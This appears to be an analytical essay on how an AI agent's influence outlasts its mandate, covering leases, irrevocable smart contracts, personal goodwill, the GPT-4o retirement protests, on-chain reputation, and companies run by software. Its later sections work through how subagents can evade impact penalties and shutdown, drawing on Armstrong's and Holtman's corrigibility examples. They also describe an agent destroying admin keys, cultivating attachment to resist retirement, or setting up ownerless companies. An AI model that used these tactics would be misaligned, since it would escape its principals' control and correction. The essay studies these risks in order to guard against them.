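Suppose Andon Labs switched Luna off permanently six months into the lease. As the tenant, Andon Labs would still owe the remaining 30 months of rent, $225,000. The staff would still have an employer and would still have the employee handbook that Luna wrote. Suppliers could demand payment for anything Luna had ordered, and the shop would have to sell the artists' work on its shelves for them or return it. The shop would also have no price tags, because customers ask Luna what things cost. An early end is plausible. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's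 AI-run Store* (2026), published in mid-September, pointed readers to a report of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

Andon Labs would know about the lease and the employment contracts because it made them. It would have to look for the consignment deals, and asking Luna might not be enough. Months before the dismissal, Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, and the worker kept arriving late until Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the rules. A register of commitments would therefore be more reliable than the agent's memory.

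The lease will probably outlast the current model even if Luna stays. Petersson said in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that the company would change models as better ones came out. Each new model would take over the deals an earlier one made. The artists would keep the same claims, because their deals are with Andon Labs, not the model.

### Limits on what a predecessor can commit

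Governments have long dealt with office-holders who make commitments shortly before they leave. American courts generally hold that a local council cannot use its governmental powers, such as its power to make policy or regulate, to bind later councils. When a council acts more like a business, for example by buying water or renting a building, it can usually make a reasonable contract in good faith that runs past its term. States draw the line between these two roles differently, and contracts to employ senior officials have caused particular trouble.

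If a court finds that the council gave away governmental power, the counterparty loses the remaining years of the contract, though some states let it recover the value of work already done. If the contract is ordinary business, the counterparty keeps it for the full term. The US Constitution also limits the power of states and their local governments to pass laws that impair existing contracts.

If the invented firm were a town, its supply contract would therefore probably stand, since buying supplies is among the most businesslike things a council does. A clause that gave the departed agent the final say over the town's purchasing policy would be much more vulnerable. The rule comes fairly close to separating contracts that cost money from contracts that keep control over later decisions, but it doesn't restrict the first kind, even when they are very expensive.

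Chicago's parking meters are an expensive example, and they also make the separation look less tidy. In December 2008 the city council approved a 75-year lease of about 36,000 metered spaces to a private company, which paid roughly $1.15 billion up front. Chicago elects its council every four years, so the lease covers nearly 19 council terms. In 2009 the city's Inspector General estimated that the city had received about $974 million less than the meters would have been worth to it had it kept them on the same terms. On that estimate, the city got a little over half their value. (Any valuation over 75 years depends heavily on how much one discounts distant income.)

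The city spent most of the payment within a few years, so later councils inherited the lease without much of the money. The lease also limits how they can use their streets. The city can still remove metered spaces to make room for a bus lane, but it generally has to compensate the company for the lost revenue. This works much like the exit fee in the invented contract, because the current council can still decide but has to pay under terms agreed to by a council that left office long ago.

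Caretaker conventions address the problem before contracts are signed. In Australia, they apply from the dissolution of the House of Representatives until the election result is clear or, if the government changes, until the new one takes office. During this period, the government avoids major policy decisions, significant appointments and major contracts that would commit its successor. If a contract cannot wait, official guidance suggests consulting the opposition or including a clause that lets the next government end it.

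Courts do not enforce these conventions, so a contract signed in breach of them is normally still valid. The conventions also do not affect anything the government signed before the caretaker period began. If the last month of the purchasing agent's mandate had been a caretaker period, the supply contract would have been signed about five months before it started. A period long enough to include the contract would have to cover the entire second half of the mandate, and the agent would be of little use as a buyer if it could not make major purchases for that long.

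Under section 365 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a bankrupt company can, with the court's approval, reject a contract that both sides still have to perform, no matter when it was signed. It can also keep the contract, and often transfer it to someone else. Rejection leaves the other party with a claim for damages, which usually ranks with those of other unsecured creditors. If the firm went bankrupt and rejected the supply contract, the supplier might claim its $90,000 but collect only $9,000 if unsecured creditors received ten cents on the dollar.

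However, rejecting a contract in bankruptcy does not erase it. In *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), a company had licensed its trademarks, gone bankrupt and rejected the licence. It argued that the licensee had lost the right to use the trademarks. The US Supreme Court held that rejection has the same effect as a breach outside bankruptcy, so the company could stop performing its own obligations but could not take back rights it had already granted.

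The Court gave the example of a dealer that leases a photocopier to a law firm and promises to service it. If the dealer stops servicing it, the law firm can keep the machine and go on paying for it, and the dealer cannot use its own breach to take the machine back. Similarly, if the purchasing agent had licensed its own firm's brand to the supplier for 36 months, that firm could reject the agreement, but the supplier could still use the brand.

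The larger obstacle is that the firm isn't bankrupt, and losing an agent doesn't give a solvent company the right to reject a contract. The firm would have to negotiate with the supplier, or breach the contract and pay the damages in full.

### Programs whose keys are gone

A party to an ordinary contract can stop performing and face the consequences, but some smart contracts remove that option. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, and it runs when somebody sends it a transaction. Its developers may keep an administrator's key that lets them alter or pause the program, but if they give up the only such key, nobody can do either.

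Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a speculative design work about AI agents whose owners die, write that smart contracts cannot be recalled once deployed, even by their authors. That is true unless an administrator still holds a working key. Their example is The DAO, an investment fund run by code, which could be halted in 2016 only through a contested "hard fork", a change to the rules of the whole network.

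Tornado Cash pools deposits of cryptocurrency and lets users withdraw the money to new addresses, so that outsiders cannot easily trace it. In 2020 its developers deliberately and permanently gave up their ability to change the programs that run the pools. Two years later the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers, among others, had used it to launder stolen funds.

Several users challenged the sanctions in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them on the unchangeable programs. The sanctions statute allowed the Treasury to block property, and the court held that these programs were not property because no one could own them, control them or keep others from using them. It also noted that anyone with an internet connection had been able to use them throughout. The decision concerned only the reach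 of that statute, and the court distinguished these programs from ones that somebody can still change.

The purchasing agent could have used the same technique by putting $600,000 of the firm's money into a program that pays the supplier $20,000 a month, and then destroying the only administrator key. An auditor would find no credential left to return. The firm and the supplier could agree to end an ordinary contract, but this program would keep paying even if both wanted it to stop, and the firm would have to rely on the supplier to send the money back.

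The agent might also have tied each payment to a published market price. Article 6 of the UN's model law allows both contracts written in code and terms that draw on changing data. The program would then keep responding to new circumstances according to the agent's formula, so the agent would still be steering the payments in a way no one could correct.

Outsiders might still be able to interrupt the payments to the supplier. Discussing AI agents on blockchains, Hu and Fangting suggest that websites could delist the agents, services that supply outside data could refuse to serve them, and issuers of stablecoins (tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency) could freeze funds. But the firm would have to persuade one of these third parties to act. If the agent had handed over the administrator's key instead of destroying it, the agent would still have given up its power over the program,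 and the firm could have stopped the payments itself.

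## Relationships and reputation that stay with the agent

A purchasing agent cannot hand over a supplier's good opinion the way it can hand over the key to a program. The supplier still thinks well of the agent after the firm has cancelled all 14 of the agent's credentials.

A reputation is what other people expect of an agent, for instance that it will pay on time or won't haggle over a late delivery. Some of what people loosely call an agent's reputation belongs to an account. A seller's star rating, mailbox of enquiries and customer list all pass to whoever gets the password. The agent keeps its relationships with the people who would follow it to a new account with no ratings.

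This distinction hardly matters for most software, because few people care which program is behind an account. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) describes a newer kind of personal agent that has a mailbox and a long-term memory, and builds up a history with its principal. Meta's Muse, for example, gives the agent its own email address. Su notes that a principal can replace such an agent, but only by breaking the continuity of that history.

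### Enterprise and personal goodwill

Courts have drawn the same distinction when valuing a business's goodwill, the part of its value, beyond premises and stock, that comes from customers' tendency to return. Enterprise goodwill stays with the business. For example, a dental practice on a busy corner will keep many of its patients under a new dentist. Personal goodwill goes with an individual, so patients who came for one dentist's manner may leave when she does.

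In a divorce, many American states divide enterprise goodwill between the spouses but leave personal goodwill with the spouse who has it, because it is hard to separate from that person's future earnings. Other states divide both. The distinction also affects tax. When an ordinary US corporation sells goodwill and passes the money to its owner, both may owe tax, whereas an owner who sells personal goodwill pays tax once.

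In *Martin Ice Cream Co. v. Commissioner* (1998), the US Tax Court ruled that Arnold Strassberg, an ice-cream distributor, personally owned his business relationships. He had spent years getting to know the people who ran supermarket chains, and he used those relationships and an oral agreement with the founder of Häagen-Dazs to get the brand into supermarkets. A later owner of Häagen-Dazs bought out the distribution rights, and the tax authority argued that Strassberg's company had owned the relationships. The court disagreed because Strassberg had never signed an employment contract with the company or promised not to compete with it. Courts have ruled that the company owned the relationships in cases where an owner had made such a promise.

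The firm could find out which of its 25 supplier contacts are loyal to the old agent by introducing all of them to the new buyer. Suppose 20 of them start writing to the new buyer and offer the same terms as before. Their relationship was with the firm, and the agent was only their point of contact. The other five still tell the old agent first when goods are scarce, and would do so whoever it was buying for. Those five relationships are the agent's personal goodwill. If the agent's developer next hires it out to a competitor, those suppliers may give the firm lower priority.

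Human buyers also keep their friends when they leave, and few employers would call that an abuse. But an AI agent's developer can run it for several of the firm's competitors at once. The firm can also keep a copy of the agent, which no company could do with Strassberg. If the contract gives the firm the agent's memory and the right to keep running the model, the five suppliers may be unable to tell the copy from the buyer they liked.

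Suppliers may also go on believing that the agent still buys for the firm. They cannot see that the firm has ended the mandate, and a new order from the usual address looks like the earlier orders the firm paid for. Under American agency law, a former agent's act can bind a principal if the outsider reasonably believes the agent still has authority and that belief traces back to the principal's own conduct, such as honouring a year of earlier orders. (For software, a court might reach the same result through the rules on attribution.) If the agent orders another $20,000 of goods a week after it leaves, and nobody has told the supplier, the firm may have to pay. Notice largely removes the risk, because a supplier that knows the mandate has ended can no longer reasonably rely on it. The firm should write to each of the 25 contacts itself, since they could easily miss a notice on its website.

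### Former chief executives who stay as chair

A former chief executive may still influence what a company does, even though everyone there knows they have stepped down. Quigley and Hambrick (2012), in *When the Former CEO Stays On as Board Chair*, studied 181 changes of chief executive between 1994 and 2006 at listed American computer hardware, software and electronics companies with revenue above $100 million. The former chief stayed on as board chair for at least a year in 39% of cases, and for at least three years in 26%.

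For up to five years after each change, Quigley and Hambrick measured how far the company's spending on advertising, research and overheads, relative to sales, had moved from its level before the change. A full year with the predecessor as chair was associated with about 24% less movement. (The coefficient is −0.28 on a logarithmic scale, and its standard error implies a range of about 4% to 40%.) Changes in return on assets and shareholder returns were smaller too, by about 29%. New chiefs whose predecessor stayed as chair sold fewer businesses and parted with fewer of the old executives. They made about as many acquisitions and hired about as many new executives as other new chiefs, so they seem to have been freer to add to a predecessor's work than to undo it.

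Boards that want continuity are more likely to keep the old chief as chair, which could produce the same pattern even if the chair had no influence. Quigley and Hambrick controlled for earlier performance, forced departures and outside appointments, and applied a statistical correction for unobserved reasons a board might keep the old chief. These steps reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

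The influence seems to have come from the post of chair. Founders, large shareholders and long-serving chiefs restrained their successors no more than other predecessors did. In the first year after the old chief left the chair, spending shifted about 16% more, and companies also shed more businesses and executives. In this setting, there is little sign of personal influence that survives a complete departure. A former chief who stays as chair is more like a purchasing agent that has kept one of its 14 credentials. The data do not show how the restraint worked. Harvey Golub, a former chief executive of American Express, thought that a successor might avoid changes to spare the predecessor's feelings, in which case the chair would never have to veto anything.

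Fahlenbrach, Minton and Pan were more favourable in *Former CEO Directors* (2011). They found that companies with a former chief on the board had better accounting performance on average, and could bring the former chief back if a successor did very badly. They counted any seat on the board and asked mainly whether the company benefited, so both studies could be right. Quigley and Hambrick did find that a retained predecessor held back large gains more clearly than large losses, but they had not predicted this, and the two estimates are too imprecise to say confidently that they differ. The board controls whether a former chief returns, much as a firm controls its archive of a retired agent.

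### The two retirements of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had no remaining role when OpenAI first withdrew it, but users' protests brought it back. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, and it was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days, by Wu's count in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, and most users lost access to the older model. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). Paying subscribers regained access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

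On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model earlier because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It added that their feedback had since shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

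The 0.1% figure may understate how common the attachment was, because it is a share of all ChatGPT users and OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is hundreds of thousands of people.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the model remained available through the API, which lets other companies build it into their software. Some users could therefore have kept using it through those companies, though perhaps not quite the same model. Wu notes that four days after the retirement, OpenAI also removed the API version that had tracked the one in ChatGPT, leaving an older fixed version from November 2024.

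*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first protest, between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, 13% described work that relied on it, and 6% did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so the percentages describe the protest, not ChatGPT users in general.

The service these users paid for was still running, but some felt that the companion they had found there was gone. One, who called the model Rui, wrote that without 4o "he's not Rui". The relationship is close to personal goodwill, because it belonged to the model and keeping the account could not preserve it. Yet few posts described moving to another service. Lai's explanation is that users saw the companion as inseparable from OpenAI's platform, so they could not follow it elsewhere and could only protest.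 Of the 31 posts that described the change in the most coercive terms, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. Those 31 posts were no more likely than the rest to express grief or betrayal, so anger at losing a choice and attachment to a companion may be partly separate.

Wu collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and classified them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the retired model. Users' reasons for keeping GPT-4o included their relationship with it, doubts about the replacement, and objections to how OpenAI made its decisions. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes comments in Japanese and English from people mourning a friend or companion, and others from people who complained only about the new model's weak reasoning. Someone who prefers the old model because it does a job better is making an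 ordinary choice between products, so not every such complaint reflects the old model's influence.

Even so, OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days in August 2025, and doing so took little effort, which fits the definition of a way back in. GPT-4o also had a lasting effect on its successors, because OpenAI adjusted them to suit people who missed it.

### Attachment that the agent cultivates

None of this research shows that GPT-4o set out to make users defend it. An agent that answers patiently at any hour may win people's affection as a by-product of doing its job. An agent cultivates attachment when it goes beyond what its job requires to bind people to itself.

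A developer can also cultivate users' attachment to its models. OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering, and later listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among the improvements in GPT-5. Lai argues that a company that deliberately gives its systems companion-like personas cannot treat retiring one of those systems as a purely technical matter. Lai's suggestions include archives, optional access to the old model, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to the new model.

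*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment itself a safety concern. The warning also applies when the attachment is an unintended by-product, because a company that gives in to its users still loses some of its freedom to retire the model. Intent matters more for deciding whether the agent did something wrong.

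The firm could look for evidence in the purchasing agent's messages with suppliers. Thanking a supplier for a quick delivery is ordinary politeness. Asking the supplier to write only to the agent's private address, hinting that the firm's staff are slow to pay, or keeping quiet about the successor would do nothing for the firm. The most informative cases are when serving the firm well would weaken the agent's own position. An agent with no aim beyond its mandate would introduce its successor early, even though some suppliers would then transfer their loyalty. How warmly suppliers speak of the agent is poor evidence either way.

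### Reputation records that travel

Most of this trust is informal, but developers have begun to build permanent public records of it. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a draft standard for Ethereum, a public blockchain, that would let AI agents from different organisations find and assess one another. Its three registries record, in Singh's (2026) summary, who an agent is, what its clients say about it, and whether independent validators have checked its work. Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* lists working identity and reputation contracts on Base, another blockchain network.

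The details have changed between drafts. In an earlier revision published by Ethereum, registering an agent creates a unique token linked to a file with the agent's name, description and contact addresses. Whoever owns the token owns the agent's entry, and can transfer it or let someone else manage it. Clients give the agent a score from 0 to 100, and may add labels and a link to a fuller report. Only the client who left a score can revoke it, but anyone can still read it afterward. The agent can reply to a score but cannot remove it. Nobody can delete the links stored on the blockchain, though a linked file may disappear if its host stops storing it.

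Emptying the agent's wallet changes none of this, because the standard leaves payments to other systems. If the purchasing agent had such an entry and sent back its $310,000, every score would remain. The firm would gain control of the entry only by receiving the token, or the key to the address that holds it. A blockchain agent that runs out of money only freezes, as Hu and Fangting point out. Anyone who sends it funds can revive it, with its old scores still in place.

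A reputation is supposed to help people predict how an agent will behave, but a record that someone can sell separately from the agent may stop doing so. Antoine (2026), in *ERC-8004*, imagines a customer about to give a $15,000 job to an agent with 340 feedback entries. If the token had been transferred the day before, the new owner could have put a different agent behind it, and the customer would be relying on a record that this agent had not earned. The transfer is public, so a careful customer could notice it.

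These records probably have little influence for now. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that the feedback network was sparse and that agents rarely rated one another. According to Ethereum's text, people can also inflate an agent's scores with fake clients.

### Does the agent deserve to keep its good name?

Taking away an agent's earned good reputation at the end of the mandate could be seen as confiscation, and as far as the suppliers' opinions go, this seems right. The firm has no business making suppliers forget an agent that treated them well, and they have their own reasons to remember whom they can trust. A competent human buyer would also have left with some goodwill, so a good name alone adds nothing to the agent's leftover influence when measured against the replacement baseline.

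Wiping records would also do the most for the agents that deserve it least. An agent that had cheated its suppliers would start again level with one that had paid every bill. (An agent certain to lose its reputation would also have less reason to protect it.)

The objection is weaker for the exclusive benefits of a relationship. Strassberg brought his own relationships to his company, but the purchasing agent made all 25 contacts while working for the firm. If suppliers trust the agent because $20,000 arrived on time every month, much of that trust is due to the firm's money. Unlike a human buyer, an AI agent also doesn't depend on its reputation for a living. The income from its next job goes to its developer or operator, who could negotiate over contacts before the mandate starts and set a price accordingly.

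The firm can therefore leave the agent's honest record alone and still require the agent to stop presenting itself as the firm's buyer and to forward messages meant for the firm. A ban on using the five loyal suppliers' favour to help a competitor goes further, because it limits what the agent can do with an opinion the suppliers freely hold. If the firm wants that protection, it can pay for it in the original contract, much as the buyer of a business pays the seller not to compete.

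## Subagents and companies the agent created

The purchasing agent's developer might promise not to use the five loyal suppliers against the firm, but the two subagents would still order stock every week without asking anyone. A created agent is the clearest case of continuing influence because it can keep working even when the agent that made it has no credentials, money or contacts left.

AI agents now commonly create subagents to speed up work. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an article on how the law could tell AI agents apart, cites a developer's claim that its model, Kimi K2.5, can direct up to 100 subagents on a complex task. The subagents relevant here are those that keep running after the task is over.

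The subagents and companies an agent creates differ in how they decide what to do. Suppose a firm uses 200 boxes a week, then loses a customer and needs only 100. A subagent under direction asks the firm's purchasing agent each week how many boxes to buy. Once the purchasing agent is shut off, the subagent gets no new instructions and will probably stop ordering or repeat its last order. If the purchasing agent is still running somewhere and can answer, it is still buying for the firm, even if its credentials have been revoked.

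An independent successor has its own stock target, list of suppliers and spending limit. When the firm's needs fall to 100 boxes, the successor orders 100 without help from the agent that created it. The subagent described earlier, which buys when stock drops below a target the purchasing agent set, is a simple successor.

A scheduled program with no judgement orders 200 boxes every Monday whatever the circumstances, so it is a lasting effect, much like a contract for fixed quantities. It can still do more damage than the successor, since after 30 weeks the firm would have 3,000 boxes it didn't need. But anyone who finds the schedule can predict that damage, whereas a successor may respond to new circumstances in ways its maker never considered.

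### How a subagent escapes an impact penalty

Any agent that has handed everything back scores well on an agent-centred measure of impact. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) shows that an agent can also keep a good score when it creates a subagent, even if the firm runs the measure all year.

His example is a robot on a grid, which moves one square per turn. It earns a reward the first time any robot steps on a blue button in the east. Three loose pieces lie to its west, and it can assemble them into a second robot with the same abilities. The designer uses attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary goal, reaching a red button, so the robot is penalized for any change in how well it could pursue that goal. The closer it is to the red button, the higher its attainable utility.

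Suppose the penalty compares each action with doing nothing on that turn, as the published formula does. The robot can then proceed as follows.

1. It assembles the subagent beside itself, without legs. The robot's own route to the red button is as short as before, so the penalty is zero.
2. It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and after that to do whatever the robot wants done.
3. It attaches the legs and switches the subagent on. The two idle turns ensure that the subagent can neither help nor hinder the robot if it heads for the red button now, so the penalty is still zero.
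4. From then on the robot does nothing. The formula compares doing nothing with doing nothing, and the penalty stays at zero whatever the subagent does.

Krakovna and colleagues' technique of running both worlds forward closes part of this gap. If the robot follows some active policy in the simulated worlds, it can program the subagent to behave well only while the robot follows that policy, which it never does in reality. If the robot is idle in both simulated worlds, this trick fails because the robot is idle in reality too, so the subagent can't tell the cases apart. The comparison then works like the inaction baseline.

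An agent can often use a subagent to avoid the penalty under that baseline as well. In Armstrong's grid nothing happens if the robot never acts, so the baseline is its starting position, eight squares from the red button. Suppose the penalty counts only gains in ability. A short corridor to the blue button passes right beside the red one, while a longer corridor stays far from it. As an invented example, let the red button be worth 1 and let each turn of delay take off 10%. From eight squares away, the robot's attainable utility is 0.9^8, or about 0.43. From the square beside the button it is 0.9, so a robot in the short corridor would face a penalty of 0.47. But the robot can stay where it started and send the subagent instead. When the subagent is beside the red button, the robot's attainable utility is still 0.43, so it incurs no penalty.

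Armstrong points out that counting the subagent's abilities too would require defining a subagent. A boulder rolling down the short corridor could press the blue button just as well as a subagent could, but it makes no sense to ask how quickly a boulder could reach the red button if it tried. A subagent with fixed programming is hard to distinguish from the boulder.

The escape works only if the robot gives up control, a condition that Naiff and Goel also emphasise. If the robot could shout "go south!" and the subagent would obey, the robot could have the red button pressed in one turn, and its attainable utility would jump to 0.9. The measure is therefore much better at detecting a subagent that still takes orders than one that no longer needs them, but a departing agent is most likely to leave the second kind.

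Creating the subagent must also leave the robot's score unchanged, but its parts use up resources, and a badly placed subagent could block the robot's path. The robot can build only a subagent whose program keeps it off the red button. Otherwise, the robot could get the button pressed simply by waiting, and the penalty would rise as soon as the subagent existed. Naiff and Goel consider such restrictions loose because they limit what the subagent does but still let it acquire the power to do much more.

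A penalty on losses works better. If the robot can get the subagent moving only by giving it the robot's own legs, the robot can no longer reach the red button, and it incurs a penalty unless the subagent will go there on its orders. Relative reachability counts only losses, so under the inaction baseline a subagent doesn't defeat it. However, Naiff and Goel add that a subagent still lets an agent gain power, and that a powerful enough agent can change the world a great deal while keeping every state within reach.

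If the penalty counts both gains and losses, the robot needs a subagent that obeys, but too slowly to raise the robot's score. Armstrong compares this to a person who isn't allowed to carry much cash but keeps a bank card in their pocket.

Another approach, known as "twenty billion questions", tracks a huge list of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, instead of abilities. A change to one of these facts counts the same whether the agent or its subagent caused it.

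| What the penalty counts | Baseline | Can a subagent get round it? |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in the agent's abilities | Doing nothing this turn | Yes, almost completely |
| Gains in the agent's abilities | Never having acted | Yes, if the agent gives up control |
| Losses in the agent's abilities | Never having acted | No |
| Gains and losses | Never having acted | Often, with a partly obedient subagent |
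| Changes in listed facts | Never having acted | No |

Armstrong worked out these programs by hand for small grids, so they show what is possible, not what a trained agent would do. He argues that the results are general, although an agent with many auxiliary goals would have to satisfy many constraints at once. An imperfect solution would be enough, since a subagent is worth building whenever it lowers the agent's penalty. A subagent isn't strictly necessary. A robot that disabled its own ability to turn could walk down the short corridor without penalty, and Naiff and Goel note that an agent could persuade a person to act for it.

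This gives the firm another reason to measure its own options, since the subagents reduce its ability to stop buying whether or not they take orders from the purchasing agent. But that measurement doesn't show who is responsible. A commenter on Armstrong's post illustrated this with a couple whose son breaks a vase, where whether one blames the parents depends partly on the son's age.

### A factory with a second assembly line

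Instead of penalising subagents, designers could try to ensure that an agent builds only ones that people can stop. Soares and his co-authors made this a requirement in a 2015 paper on corrigibility, which means not resisting correction or shutdown. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) lists their five requirements, the fourth of which is that an agent should have an incentive to create subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands. Soares and his co-authors proved that the designs they considered failed this requirement, and concluded that the problem of corrigibility was wide open.

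Holtman tested his own designs in a simulated car factory, which he first described in 2019. The agent running the factory can make 10 cars at each step. A petrol car earns 2 points until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 points afterwards. An electric car always earns 1 point. If the agent doesn't interfere, people press the button at the end of step 6. The agent can also make 9 cars instead of 10 and use the spare capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later.

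In one set of runs, Holtman compared four designs for a main agent that can interrupt production to build a second assembly line, run by a subagent, that makes only petrol cars. One version of the subagent stops when the main agent signals it. The other, which costs the same to build, cannot receive the signal and makes petrol cars forever.

| Design of the main agent | Second line it builds | Behaviour towards the button |
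|---|---|---|
| No correction | Stoppable | Lobbies to delay it |
| Full correction | Either, with no preference | Does not lobby |
| Full correction and a penalty term | Stoppable | Does not lobby |
| Correction at 90% strength | Stoppable | Lobbies a little |

The uncorrected agent plans for what will happen after the press. A line it couldn't stop would then lose 20 points a step, so the agent has its own reason to build one it can stop. But planning ahead also gives it a reason to delay the press.

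Holtman's correction removes that reason by adjusting the agent's score when the button is pressed, so that the agent expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses it. Before the press, the agent therefore plans more or less as if the press will never come. A stop function has no value in such a plan, so the agent is also indifferent to whether the subagent has one.

The penalty term restores the missing incentive. At each step, it subtracts 10,000 points if an agent with the post-press goals, starting from the current situation, could not expect to score at least 5. A rough calculation shows why this rules out the unstoppable line. After the press, that line would lose 20 points a step while the main line earned 10 from electric cars, for a net loss of 10. Holtman discounts each later step by 10%, so over an unlimited run the total is −100. With a stoppable line there is one bad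 step at −10, and then the factory earns 10 a step, for a total of 80. (The simulated factory has a limited life, which brings both totals closer to zero.)

There is one bad step because the agent sends the stop signal only after the press, and the signal takes a step to arrive. During that step, the second line makes another 10 petrol cars.

Holtman points out that the penalty term also has a loophole. Suppose the agent builds a line that makes petrol engines and puts another subagent in charge. The post-press goals count only finished cars, so engines incur no penalty, and none of the four designs gives the agent a reason to make this subagent stoppable. A designer could penalise every unstoppable subagent directly, but would have to define both "subagent" and "stopped" without leaving gaps. Alternatively, society could ensure that components with built-in stop functions are always the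 cheapest to buy.

Holtman's proofs rely instead on a natural incentive. An agent that is unsure what it will need later should prefer subagents that it can stop and redirect. That seems reasonable for an agent with a long future, but the incentive is much weaker for one whose mandate is about to end. The purchasing agent will not need to redirect its subagents after the last day, so on this reasoning it has little to gain by making them easy to stop.

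An off switch that works on the main agent may not stop its subagents. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, designed an interlock that stops an agent once the value it expects to achieve passes a set limit. That expected value includes what subagents would contribute, so the interlock may trip before the agent has finished building its first subagent. If it trips later, it stops the main agent, "but it won't automatically stop the sub-agent". The subagent probably won't have its own interlock, because the main agent builds it to improve the main agent's score, and an interlock wouldn't help with that. Holtman called the general problem of stopping every subagent in an emergency "still unsolved".

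*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the 2025 design that ranks an agent's objectives, has since made some theoretical progress by extending its guarantees to agents that create other agents over many steps. These guarantees limit the probability of a violation but do not rule one out, and the limit depends on how accurately the agent has learned its objectives.

### Companies run by software

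The warehousing company is harder to deal with than a subagent, because it can own property and make contracts in its own name. If the firm owns the company, the firm can appoint new managers or dissolve it. But the agent might have set up the company so that nobody can do either.

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued for more than a decade that existing US law lets software control a company. The founders of a limited liability company can write most of its internal rules. A founder can therefore commit the company to carry out a program's decisions and then resign, leaving it with no members. A uniform statute that many states follow dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members, and lawyers disagree about whether the founders can override this. If the warehousing company took this form, the purchasing agent would have no shares to return, and there would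 be no owner to vote to remove the program.

*Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, a 2026 essay on whether AI agents should have to hold assets, reports that President Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them. It also reports that several US states introduced bills to bar AI from legal personhood.

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that AI systems would run but identifiable humans would have to own. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An AI manager would hold a cryptographic master key, and the law would attribute an action to the company only if the action carried a valid signature. The manager could give other AI systems tokens with narrower powers, such as approving purchases of up to $100. A public registry would record the keys and the owners, so a supplier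 could check within a fraction of a second whether an agent had authority to place an order.

The case for A-corps is about accountability. Arbel and colleagues imagine a person who lets an AI system speed up their home internet. The system makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' programs. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because one of the programs has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs have already vanished, and none of the rest reports having authorised the connection. With an A-corp, investigators could trace the signatures to a company that still existed, with assets and an owner on record. The owner would normally lose no more than their stake, although courts could hold the owner liable for more in cases such as fraud or inadequate funding.

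A-corps would also help a firm find the agents that its agent created. If each subagent needed a token to place an order, the chain of tokens would lead the firm to both of the purchasing agent's subagents, and the firm could have the tokens revoked. The chain would not lead to a subagent that had its own money and never acted in the company's name.

An A-corp's permanence makes it easy to sue, but it could also prolong the agent's influence. If a developer shuts down one copy of the AI manager, the company keeps its property, reputation and commitments. Arbel and colleagues also see this as a safety advantage, because an AI system might have less reason to resist shutdown if the company through which it pursues its goals will carry on. They accept that it might also care about its own survival. But a principal ends a mandate partly to stop the agent pursuing its goals with the principal's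 resources, and an agent that accepts shutdown because its company will continue the work has given up very little.

The account of how A-corps would develop strengthens this objection. A manager has reason to share its master key only with AI systems that have the same goals, because anyone else with the key could spend the company's money on something different. Companies whose managers choose badly will tend to run out of money, so the companies that last should be the ones best at passing a manager's goals on to the next manager. For a principal, such a company would be a source of continuing influence, funded from the company's own bank account.

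Human ownership is the proposed safeguard, and it would protect the principal well if the owner could cancel the master key at any time. If the owner had handed over the only key, they might be unable to stop the AI manager from signing contracts. The registry that Arbel and colleagues propose could help by recording an expiry date for each permission. If the purchasing agent's key to the warehousing company expired on the last day of its 12-month mandate, the agent could do no further business through the company, although the company would still owe whatever it had already promised.

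Ordinary company law already separates a company's liability for its past actions from its power to do business. A dissolved Delaware corporation continues to exist for at least three years so that it can settle its debts and defend lawsuits, but it may not carry on its old business. The same rule for A-corps would leave creditors with a company to sue while ending the AI manager's power to start anything new. This would answer much of the persistence objection, provided that someone had the authority to dissolve the company and was willing to do so.

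The owner on record might be an owner in name only. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* points out that an agent could pay someone to open an account and act as a legal shield, or operate through a shell company with nothing worth seizing. In Hu and Fangting's design fiction, the rules require every AI agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and heir, but one agent hires people to pass the identity checks, invents an owner and inherits itself. The story is speculative, but some real companies have a similar weakness, because their registered directors have never made a decision.

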